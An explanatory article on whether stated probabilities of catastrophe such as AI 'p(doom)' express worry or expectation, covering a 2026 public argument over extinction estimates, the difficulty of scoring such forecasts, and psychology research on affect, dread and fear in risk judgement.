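# Do Stated Probabilities of Catastrophe Measure Worry or Expectation?

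## What might a stated probability of catastrophe express besides a belief?

A stated probability of catastrophe is the number a person gives when asked how likely it is that nuclear war, a pandemic, artificial intelligence or another danger will kill much or all of humanity. Researchers collect these numbers in surveys and forecasting tournaments, and journalists ask for them in interviews. For AI, the number is nicknamed p(doom), for "probability of doom". Psychologists have found that people judge how risky something is partly by how they feel about it, a habit they call the affect heuristic. So although people usually quote these numbers as reports of what the speaker expects, a person who says "10%" may be expressing worry as well as expectation, or instead of it, and a person who says "0.1%" may be expressing calm.

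### The p(doom) argument of September 2026

Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post about a resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).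 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a figure of 25% a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

These three answers are to different questions. Amodei's 25% was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which specified neither a death toll nor a deadline. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, warned the same week of an irreversible loss of control, after which "most people could die". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are as bad as extinction. The post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several things the term can mean, including the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to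 200 years, and the chance that everyone dies soon after someone builds superintelligence. A person who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving, and humanity a 50% chance of dying if it does, could honestly answer "50%" or "10%", depending on whether the answer assumes that superintelligence arrives.

Definitions also get lost as people repeat the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030". These errors matter because changing the deadline alone can change a forecast by a large factor. In September, the median forecast from four large language models on the institute's disaster forecasting dashboard gave a 0.47% probability that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity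 by the end of 2030, and 6% by the end of 2050.

Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier called such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Even Hinton told CNN that people who offer these probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", and Axios repeated the remark in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

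Complaints of this kind treat thin evidence and emotion as the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue almost entirely about evidence. They point out that nobody has a set of past AI extinctions to count, or a theory for calculating the odds like the one astronomers have for asteroid impacts, so a forecaster can only guess. But a guess need not express fear. Most people who have to estimate the population of Paraguay will also guess, without feeling anything in particular. Thin evidence leaves more room for emotion to influence the estimates, but it doesn't settle whether emotion does.

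People also ask for someone's p(doom) to learn where that person stands. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends this use. It argues that an AI company employee who answers "less than 1%" probably doesn't know the arguments, while a conversation with one who answers "80%" can move on to what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high figure has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose figure Shendruk lists as above 95%, dislikes the exchange of such numbers altogether. The post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes a question he would rather hear, which is what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction.

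### Credence, affect, worry and dread

Credence is the degree of belief a person actually holds. Nobody can observe it directly, so surveys record a stated probability instead. The two can differ for ordinary reasons. For example, someone whose credence is about 7% may say "10%" because it is a round number.

Affect is the most basic of the feelings involved. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person experiences as a feeling, consciously or not. An example is the slight recoil a person feels at the word "plague" before thinking about plagues.

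Worry takes longer and involves more thinking. *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* quotes a definition from the psychologist Borkovec and colleagues, who describe worry as a chain of negative, hard-to-control thoughts and images through which a person tries to solve a problem with an uncertain outcome. A parent who lies awake for a fourth night, working out where the family would go after a nuclear strike, is worrying. In research on how people perceive hazards, dread is the cluster of fear, lack of control and catastrophic potential that people associate with some dangers but not others. For example, many people feel dread about nuclear reactors but not about driving to work.

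Feelings also differ in their source. Västfjäll and colleagues imagine someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker holds out a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. The feeling about the child's situation is integral, meaning that the thing being judged causes it, while the good mood from the sunshine is incidental. When a person answers a question about nuclear war, fear from picturing the war is integral, and low spirits left over from a quarrel at breakfast are incidental. If the quarrel changes the answer, that is plainly an error. Integral fear is harder to dismiss, because it responds to the danger itself and may reflect knowledge the person cannot put into words.

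In a September statement reported by GDN Online, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", was "worried" about what the technology might soon become, and put the chance of extinction above 10%. We can't tell from the statement alone whether the worry raised the estimate, the estimate caused the worry, or neither affected the other.

### Four accounts of a stated 10%

Suppose a survey asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and a respondent writes "10%".

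The respondent may have weighed arguments and events, reached a credence of about 10%, and reported it. On this evidence account, new information should change the answer, but being frightened or comforted without learning anything new should not. The respondent may also be worried, but the worry does not affect the number.

On the distortion account, the respondent is just as sincere, but feeling has pushed the credence itself up or down. An answer of 10% might have been 3% without fear, or 30% without fondness for the technology, and nobody could tell from the answer alone. On this account, a change of feeling should change the number even when the evidence stays the same, and the respondent's plans should change too, because the belief has changed. If the feeling comes from something unrelated to the question, pointing out its source should weaken the effect. Västfjäll and colleagues describe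 research in which people mistook their mood for a reaction to whatever they were judging. The effect shrank or vanished once they realised that the mood had an unrelated cause, such as a rainy day.

Alternatively, the respondent may not have consulted a credence at all. "How likely is human extinction by 2100?" is a hard question, so the respondent may answer an easier one, "How worried am I?", and write the result as a percentage. If this substitution account is right, the number should follow the respondent's worry closely and depend little on details of the question, such as whether the date is 2100 or 2050. The respondent's plans might also fit a credence quite different from the number they gave. Västfjäll and colleagues report a similar shortcut in judgements of how good or bad something is, where people ask themselves "How do I feel about it?" and use the answer. Estimating a probability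 is a different kind of judgement, so the finding makes substitution plausible here but doesn't establish it.

In the reaction account, causation runs the other way, and the respondent worries because they believe there is a 10% chance of extinction. *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing* offers a model from clinical psychology, in which perceiving a threat starts anxiety and worry is an attempt to solve the problem the threat poses. If so, information that lowers the credence should also reduce the worry, but a breathing exercise that reduces the worry should not change the credence.

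The mathematician Timothy Gowers expected to react this way. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admits to having resisted thinking about the subject for fear of having to act on the resulting belief. Gowers wondered whether, given a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, it would be possible to look a one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. The example also complicates the account, since the prospect of worry kept Gowers from examining the evidence, which shows that feelings can influence a belief before it forms.

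| Account | How the number arises | Where the worry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | evidence → credence → number | the same evidence, separately |
| Distortion | evidence and feeling → credence → number | the feeling that shifted the credence |
| Substitution | worry → number | anything, including causes unrelated to AI |
| Reaction | evidence → credence → number | the credence |

Suppose the survey also measures worry, and that very worried respondents average 20% while unworried ones average 2%. Every row of the table would produce this result. Alarming news could have raised both worry and credence, fear could have raised some respondents' credences while calm lowered others', respondents could have reported their worry twice on two different scales, or high credences could have made people worried. The correlation can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because correlation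 is symmetric. All four could also be true of different people in the sample, and two could be true of the same person. Separating them takes a study that changes one factor and holds the others fixed, such as one that alters people's feelings but not their evidence.

All four accounts assume that the speaker is sincere. A speaker might instead exaggerate deliberately, saying "10%" while believing the probability is 1%, to win attention or to market a product through fear, as some critics accused Anthropic of doing.

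### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

With ordinary forecasts, events expose some of these errors. If a weather forecaster's gloomy moods raised the stated chance of rain, it would rain on perhaps half the days given a 70% chance, and the record would show the gap. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built the modern study of forecasting on checks of this kind, which require a measurable outcome, a deadline and a wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that all humans will die.

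Scoring forecasts of human extinction for accuracy will always favour the lower probability, because anyone who calculates the scores must have survived. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by some date and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.000001, so the second person does better, and someone who always says zero gets a perfect score. If humanity dies out, the first two would score 0.81 and about 0.998, so the first person would do better, but nobody would be left to calculate the scores.

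Narayanan and Kapoor add a difficulty that applies even to rare events that people survive. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that if the two answer different sets of questions, the exact forecaster would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score. If the two answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the same assumptions give a figure nearer a hundred thousand, which is still more than a person could carefully answer in a lifetime. A habit of inflating tiny probabilities could therefore go undetected in any realistic test.

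Narayanan and Kapoor also see a reason for forecasters to err on the high side. Under another common rule, the logarithmic score, anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. After extinction, though, nobody would be left to impose it. And an estimate isn't too high just because nobody can check it, since a complacent forecaster's 0.1% is as hard to check as a frightened forecaster's 10%.

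Forecasters have looked for substitutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard also covers lesser harms, which people can observe, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks from them. Another option is to trust people with good records on questions that have resolved, above all superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate. But their skill may not carry over to questions about catastrophe. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) observes that the best forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving, by the end of the year, one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Alexander counts that forecast among their failures.

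A third substitute, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so they can be scored without waiting for the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as traditional scoring in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it measures agreement, so forecasters who all shared the same fear or complacency would score well.

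## How does a feeling become a judgement of risk?

In traditional theories of decision-making, people judge risk by estimating how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, then multiplying the two. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of complex surgery, which is potentially risky because an error could disable or kill the patient, but less risky if the surgeon has a good record. In the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began to collect evidence that people's sense of risk depends on much more than these two estimates.

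### Dread and the unknown

*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a 1978 study in which Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. These included whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people dread it. The researchers could then see which characteristics went with high risk ratings. Psychologists call this method the psychometric paradigm.

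Many of the characteristics overlap. For example, people tend to dread hazards they think they can't control. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, usually reduces the list to two factors, sometimes with a third for the number of people exposed. The first factor, dread, covers fear, lack of control, catastrophic potential, and how involuntary and fatal a hazard seems. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* adds unfairness and danger to future generations. Hazards score high on the second, the unknown factor, if they are unfamiliar, hard to observe or slow to do harm.

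The dread factor contains beliefs about what a hazard would do as well as feelings about it, although psychologists often treat it as the emotional factor and the unknown factor as the more intellectual one. Anyone who rates human extinction has to call it fatal and catastrophic, however calm they feel, so a high dread score doesn't show that a person is frightened.

The largest recent study in this tradition supports the dread factor more clearly than the unknown one. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) had 2,360 people rate 1,004 possible sources of risk on the nine characteristics, and another 1,506 people rate how risky or safe each one was. The main dimension in the nine ratings resembled dread and had a 0.82 correlation with perceived risk. The second dimension only partly captured the unknown and explained barely more of the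 variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Because these figures describe average ratings, they help explain why people in general see one hazard as riskier than another, but not why one person sees a given hazard as riskier than someone else does.

Hussain and colleagues also compared the risk ratings with what other people had said about the same words. Emotional qualities of a word, such as how pleasant or frightening it is, had an average correlation of 0.40 with perceived risk, compared with about 0.25 for how concrete or common the word is. This fits the idea that feeling contributes to perceived risk, but the same pattern would appear if people disliked things because they are dangerous.

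Artificial intelligence was one of the 1,004 items, but Hussain and colleagues analyse the list as a whole and don't discuss AI's place on the two factors. They also finished collecting ratings in October 2022, just before ChatGPT launched, so AI's position may have changed a lot since. Other researchers have applied parts of the method to AI. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, for example, examines which tasks people want AI to be involved in, and includes the risk they perceive if the AI makes an error. It cautions that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. A rating of the risk from a mistake in one task provides little evidence of how people view an AI catastrophe.

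### One feeling, two judgements

The psychometric studies also found that people tend to see riskier things as less beneficial. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. This is puzzling because risk and benefit tend to go together in reality. Societies rarely tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless.

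In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that this inverse relationship was linked to how much a person liked the activity in question. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that the images a person associates with something like nuclear power carry positive and negative feelings. When asked how risky nuclear power is, the person consults the overall feeling, because that is quicker than listing accidents and safety measures. They suggested that people consult the same feeling when asked about benefits, which would explain why the two judgements are inversely related.

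Alhakami and Slovic's result could have another, less emotional explanation. People might think carefully about risks and benefits, then report the difference between them. Asked for the risk of X-rays, they would subtract the medical benefits and give a low figure. This would also lead them to rate high-benefit things as low in risk.

Finucane and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations by putting people under time pressure. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. Twenty-eight of them had about five seconds for each rating, and the other 26 had no time limit. Time pressure should have weakened the inverse relationship between risk and benefit ratings if students were carefully weighing risks against benefits, and strengthened it if they were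 relying on a feeling.

The link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit became stronger under time pressure. For each item, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between students' ratings of its risk and its benefit. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07, practically no relationship, to −0.71. The evidence was weaker when they calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings. That average went from −0.33 to −0.45, a difference of borderline statistical significance in a small sample.

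Their second experiment tested whether telling people about a technology's risks changed how they judged its benefits, and vice versa. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the student's group, the texts described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits, and left out the other attribute. For example, the low-risk text on nuclear power mentioned a good safety record and federal inspectors at every plant, but not the electricity the plants produce.

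After reading a text about the risks of nuclear power, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing about benefits. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the changes in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75.

The individual answers fit the theory less well than the averages do. The texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of the 657 attempts. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The full pattern that the theory predicts therefore appeared in a little under a quarter of all attempts. People's ratings of risk and benefit do influence each other, but the effect was absent from many individual answers.

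### The replication and the condition that failed

Two decades later, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. The overall result replicated well, with a correlation across the twelve combinations of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one.

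But the prediction failed in one of the four conditions. People who read that a technology had low benefits lowered their ratings of its benefits, as intended. According to the theory, they should then have liked the technology less and judged it riskier, but they didn't.

| What people read | Rating that the text left out | Predicted change | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
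| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The original data contained a hint of this. Two of the twelve combinations in 2000 went against the prediction, and both were low-benefit texts, one on nuclear power and one on food preservatives.

Efendic and colleagues offer two explanations. A dull fact, such as natural gas being no use for running a refrigerator, may not stir enough feeling to change people's other judgements about the technology. Or people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous, since nobody would put up with one that was both, and this knowledge may cancel out the effect of the feeling. Under the first explanation, the affect heuristic still holds, but only for information that people care about. The second implies that people judge risk partly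 by ordinary reasoning.

The replication also leaves the mechanism open, as Efendic and colleagues point out. Neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that a change in feeling carried the effect from one rating to the other. Participants might simply have inferred that a technology with strict inspectors must be worth the trouble. In their American sample, Efendic and colleagues found the inverse relationship somewhat stronger among people in a more pleasant mood, whereas an earlier experiment had found that a bad mood strengthened it. Few people in the new study felt bad, so the two results may not conflict, but together they don't clearly explain the role of feeling.

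### Is "affect" only attitude?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has objected, more basically, that "affect" in this research may be little more than attitude. An attitude is an overall judgement that something is good or bad, and a person can hold one without any emotion. For example, someone may strongly disapprove of food preservatives but feel nothing when they see them listed on a label.

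The definitions of affect allow for this objection. Finucane and colleagues use "affect" both for an experienced state, such as sadness, and for the goodness or badness people attach to a thing. They also compare their result to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of something leads people to rate its particular qualities more highly. None of this requires physical arousal. Efendic and colleagues add that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the two scales would measure nearly the same thing.

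The problem also appears in research on AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers a German survey that asked about the risks, benefits and overall value of AI across many topics. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, the ratings of benefit and risk together explained over 96% of the variation in the ratings of value, with benefit much the stronger predictor. Respondents may have judged value by weighing the benefits against the risks, or they may equally have had one opinion about each topic and expressed it in all three ratings, and they could have done either without feeling fear.

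If Sjöberg is right, studies of the affect heuristic reveal less about worry than the name suggests. A person who resents AI companies for using artists' work without permission might rate AI as very risky without worrying about extinction. Someone who enjoys working with AI might rate it as safe because they approve of it rather than because they feel calm. Both answers would still be biased, since approval and resentment aren't evidence about extinction, but the bias would come from being for or against AI rather than from how worried the person is.

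### When feeling and assessment part

Other psychologists have studied fear more directly, by measuring people's heart rates and observing whether they back out of things. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) draws on this work to propose that people respond to a risk in two ways at once. They assess it, mainly by considering how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and they react to it with immediate emotions such as fear and dread. Both responses influence what people do, but when the two conflict, people often act on the emotion.

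Each response also influences the other. Someone who concludes that an epidemic is coming will probably become afraid, and someone who is afraid may mistake an ordinary cough for a symptom and conclude that the epidemic has arrived. Loewenstein and colleagues think this loop helps to explain public panics, in which concern about a problem rises sharply and then collapses although the danger has hardly changed. In terms of the four accounts of a stated 10%, the theory allows for both reaction, where belief causes worry, and distortion, where feeling shifts belief, to occur in the same person within minutes.

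The theory differs from others in claiming that some things, such as vividness, change how people feel about a risk while barely changing their assessment of it. In a 1993 study, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from all causes, which would include terrorism. No consistent estimate of the probabilities could justify this, but "terrorist acts" are easier to picture than "all possible causes".

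People also tend to feel more afraid when a threat is close in time. Volunteers waiting for an electric shock were more anxious, and had faster heartbeats, if the shock was due in one minute than if it was due in twelve. In another experiment, students could earn a dollar by telling a joke to their class the following week. Nine agreed, and six of them backed out when the time came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. A later version began by showing half the students two minutes of *The Shining*. Only 6% of them agreed to tell a joke, compared with 33% of the others. The researcher, Ned Welch, reported how afraid the students were and what they chose, but not how likely they thought the joke was to fail. So the film may have worked partly by making an unfriendly audience seem more likely.

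A study of insurance against natural disasters gets closer to separating fear from expectation. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. The difference remained after Howard Kunreuther and colleagues took into account how likely people thought a disaster was. Two households with the same stated expectation could therefore behave differently because one of them had been through a flood.

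Feelings can also be insensitive to how likely an outcome is. In several experiments, researchers told volunteers how strong a coming shock would be and how likely they were to receive it. The volunteers' bodies reacted more to stronger shocks, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people react to a mental picture of the outcome, which is the same whether the chance of a shock is 5% or 50%. Weber and Hsee found that the prices people would pay for risky investments depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, but the worry people expected to feel was far less sensitive to those probabilities. Sjöberg has also reported a gap between judged risk and worry.

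Fear can be stronger or weaker than a person's judgement of the risk would justify. People with phobias often know that the thing they fear is harmless. Most people feel little fear of cars or cigarettes, even though they accept that both kill. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that evolution prepared humans to fear snakes and heights but not newer dangers. They also suggest that officials may be convinced that global warming calls for sacrifices while the public is not frightened enough to accept them. A danger that nobody has experienced and few can picture might likewise produce less fear than a person's own estimate would warrant.

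The affect heuristic and risk as feelings therefore lead to different expectations about a stated probability. If people base their judgement of risk on a feeling, as the affect heuristic holds, a frightened person should give a higher number than a calm one. If feeling and assessment can differ, as risk as feelings holds, a frightened person may sincerely give a low number. A passenger frightened by turbulence may still put the chance of a crash at one in several million, and someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% may feel little worry. The two theories are compatible, because Loewenstein and colleagues accept that feeling often informs judgement, and Finucane and colleagues never claimed that it is the only influence. But the substitution account, in which a person reports worry as a percentage, requires the number to follow the feeling closely, and the evidence for risk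 as feelings gives some reason to doubt that it always will.

A judgement made without fear is not always better. Antonio Damasio's group had patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex play a card game in which two decks paid well but carried ruinous losses. The patients understood the game and wanted to win. Unlike healthy players, they showed no bodily sign of alarm before drawing from the bad decks, and they often went bankrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the patients would have done better than healthy players if the frightening decks had been the profitable ones.

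### Ratings of "risk" are not probabilities

Most experiments on the affect heuristic asked participants how "risky" something was, on a scale from "not at all risky" to "very risky". Hussain and colleagues asked much the same question on a scale from −100 to 100. Almost none of the participants had to say how likely a particular event was by a particular date, which is an important limitation when applying the results to stated probabilities of catastrophe.

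A person can rate a risk higher because the outcome seems more likely, worse, or more dreadful. People dread nuclear war intensely, for example, but tend to judge it fairly improbable. In 1993 David Holtgrave and Elke Weber tried to predict people's ratings of financial, health and safety risks from the probabilities and values of the outcomes. Their predictions improved when they added measures of dread. Ratings of risk therefore reflect dread as well as probability and severity, but answers to a question about probability alone might not.

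This makes it impossible to convert the results into percentages. When the Oregon students lowered their rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61, they may have thought an accident less likely or less deadly, or just felt better about nuclear power. Similarly, someone who moves AI from 5 to 8 on a risk scale after watching a frightening film may have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 10%, or may still think it is 1% but have a clearer picture of what the catastrophe would be like.

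## Does fear raise the probabilities people state?

Asking people to estimate a number, such as how many deaths a disease causes each year, avoids the ambiguity of the word "risky". In a few experiments, psychologists changed how people felt before asking for such estimates, to see whether the estimates would change too.

### A sad story and unrelated deaths

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had read a short newspaper-style account of a tragic event, such as one person's death, gave higher estimates of how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occur.

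Johnson and Tversky found that reading about a death raised people's estimates for causes of death across the board, however little a cause had in common with the one in the story. A happy story lowered estimates about as broadly. If a story about a death from leukaemia had simply informed readers that leukaemia was more common than they had thought, it should have raised their estimate for leukaemia most, their estimates for other cancers somewhat, and their estimate for homicide hardly at all. Johnson and Tversky expected a pattern like this but didn't find it.

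A report of one cancer death contains no information about the number of homicides. The breadth of the effect therefore suggests that the story changed people's mood and the mood changed their estimates, as the distortion account predicts.

The mood might still have affected the estimates through memory. A sad person may remember deaths and other sad events more easily, and so give a higher estimate. Or people in a bad mood may write larger numbers for everything unpleasant without believing anything very different. Such a shift would leave the order of the dangers intact, so it would barely affect a judgement that cancer kills more people than homicide. It would matter more for a stated probability of extinction, because people usually quote that number on its own.

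### Fear and anger after September 11

Johnson and Tversky made people sad rather than afraid. The best-known experiment on fear comes from *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003). In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88.

*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes how researchers randomly assigned each respondent to a fear, anger or sadness group. The fear group wrote about what made them most afraid about the September 11 attacks, in enough detail to frighten a reader, then saw a picture and heard an audio clip warning of anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what made them angry and saw people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks.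 The sadness group saw a pregnant widow mourning her husband. Everyone then gave the chance, from 0% to 100%, that each of eight events would happen to them within 12 months, and the chance for the "average American".

Fear raised the estimates and anger lowered them. The same pattern appeared among people who were already afraid or angry. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of the gap.

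Fear and anger are both unpleasant, so the result doesn't fit the rule that bad feelings produce high numbers. Lerner and Dacher Keltner had already found in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that fearful people tend to be pessimistic about risks and angry people optimistic. Their explanation is that fear goes with a sense that events are uncertain and outside one's control, while anger goes with a sense of certainty and control. If the same holds for AI, someone furious with AI companies might give a lower probability of catastrophe than someone frightened of what they are building. The affect heuristic, which distinguishes only between good and bad feelings, would lead us to expect high numbers from both.

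The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of whether fear inflates probabilities. The researchers induced an emotion in every group, so we don't know how respondents in their ordinary mood would have answered. The fear group also heard a warning about anthrax, and two of the eight questions were about screening mail for suspicious items and taking antibiotics for anthrax, so some of the rise could be a response to the content of the warning rather than to fear.

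Other questions were about respondents' own reactions, such as whether they would travel less or have trouble sleeping because of the situation. A frightened person who expects to sleep badly is probably right, so the higher probabilities that frightened people give for these questions could be more accurate.

The researchers also removed 30 people who reported feeling none of the three emotions and 14 who skipped the questions about emotion. These people were a small part of the sample, but leaving out those unmoved by the pictures and clips could make the effect look somewhat larger than it was.

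Respondents gave very high probabilities whichever emotion they were assigned. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), they put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20% on average, and the average American's at 48%. The September 11 attacks had killed about one American in 100,000. The two averages are also inconsistent, because a representative sample's average risk should be about the same as the average American's. Fear doesn't obviously explain this gap, since most people presumably fear more for themselves than for a stranger. Fischhoff and colleagues note that hundreds of studies have found the same tendency to see oneself as safer than others, and that it may come from a wish to feel secure or from knowing more about one's own precautions than about other people's.

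Fischhoff and colleagues also found that respondents living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave somewhat higher estimates for the terrorism questions, but not for catching flu, being the victim of other violent crime or dying from any cause. By Johnson and Tversky's reasoning, if these respondents had merely been in a worse mood, their estimates for flu should have been higher too. The narrower pattern suggests that they expected terrorists to return to the same targets or felt a fear specific to terrorism, but the survey results are consistent with either explanation.

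### Recalled deaths or dread?

People might also give high numbers because they can easily think of examples. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Someone might estimate the risk of heart attacks in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one, and they could do this without feeling anything. A frightening news report could raise their estimate just by giving them another example, and the fear would be a side effect.

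*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) popularized the idea in research on risk. The researchers asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from different causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The researchers also concluded that people exaggerate sensational causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, partly because newspapers report so many of these deaths.

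Affect and availability make similar predictions, because the dangers people dread are often easy to recall. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, compared them directly. They began with 33 students in Basel and 24 types of cancer. For each of the 276 possible pairs, the students judged which cancer kills more people in Switzerland each year. They also reported how many people they knew of, directly or through family and friends, who had died of each cancer, and rated each cancer on characteristics associated with dread.

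Pachur and colleagues then checked how well recalled deaths and dread each predicted the students' choices. In pairs where each favoured one cancer over the other, recalled deaths predicted 74% of choices correctly and dread only 54%, little better than chance. But the students also said how much public money the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer, and recall and dread predicted those answers about equally well, at 60% and 62%.

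In a second study, with 85 students and 41 causes of death ranging from lightning to heart disease, the result was closer. Recall predicted 81.5% of the judgements about which cause kills more people, against 76.7% for the best measure of dread, a single question about how much dread the student felt. Recall and dread tied again at predicting judgements about the value of preventing a death, and they also tied when the researchers asked a separate group which cause represented "a higher risk of dying from it" instead of which killed more people. The change of wording seems to have given feeling a larger role, which is another reason not to assume that ratings of risk and estimates of frequency come from the same process.

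Recalled deaths were also a better guide than dread to which cancer was deadlier. When people recalled more deaths from one cancer in a pair, that cancer was the deadlier one about 72% of the time, while dread did no better than chance. Dread did much better among the 41 mixed causes, at up to 77%, probably because people dread cancer and heart disease more than whooping cough or fireworks. So dread can indicate how deadly something is when the dangers differ greatly, but not when they are similar.

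Pachur and colleagues measured recall and dread without changing either, so some students may have dreaded lung cancer because they already believed it was common.

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to settle the question with an experiment in which 143 Americans estimated the yearly death toll from 11 causes, including homicide, skin cancer and car accidents. Before each estimate, Efendić asked them to write down either two or eight people in their social circle who had died that way, and showed them either no picture or an unpleasant one, such as a cancerous stomach lining or a crashed car. A computer made both choices at random.

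People who had to think of eight deaths gave a median estimate of 30,000, compared with 25,000 for those who had to think of two. They also wanted to spend more to prevent one death, a median of $50,000 instead of $40,000. The pictures had no detectable effect on either answer.

The results seem to favor memory, but the experiment can't show that feelings don't matter, because the pictures hardly changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average went from 18.5 without a picture to 17.4 with one. Most people already find stomach cancer unpleasant to think about, and a photograph can't make it much worse.

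One problem with the test of memory is that being asked for eight names may have worked as a hint that such deaths are common. In 62.5% of the judgements, people couldn't think of anyone who had died from the cause in question. But Efendić found no effect of the request in those judgements, where a hint should also have worked.

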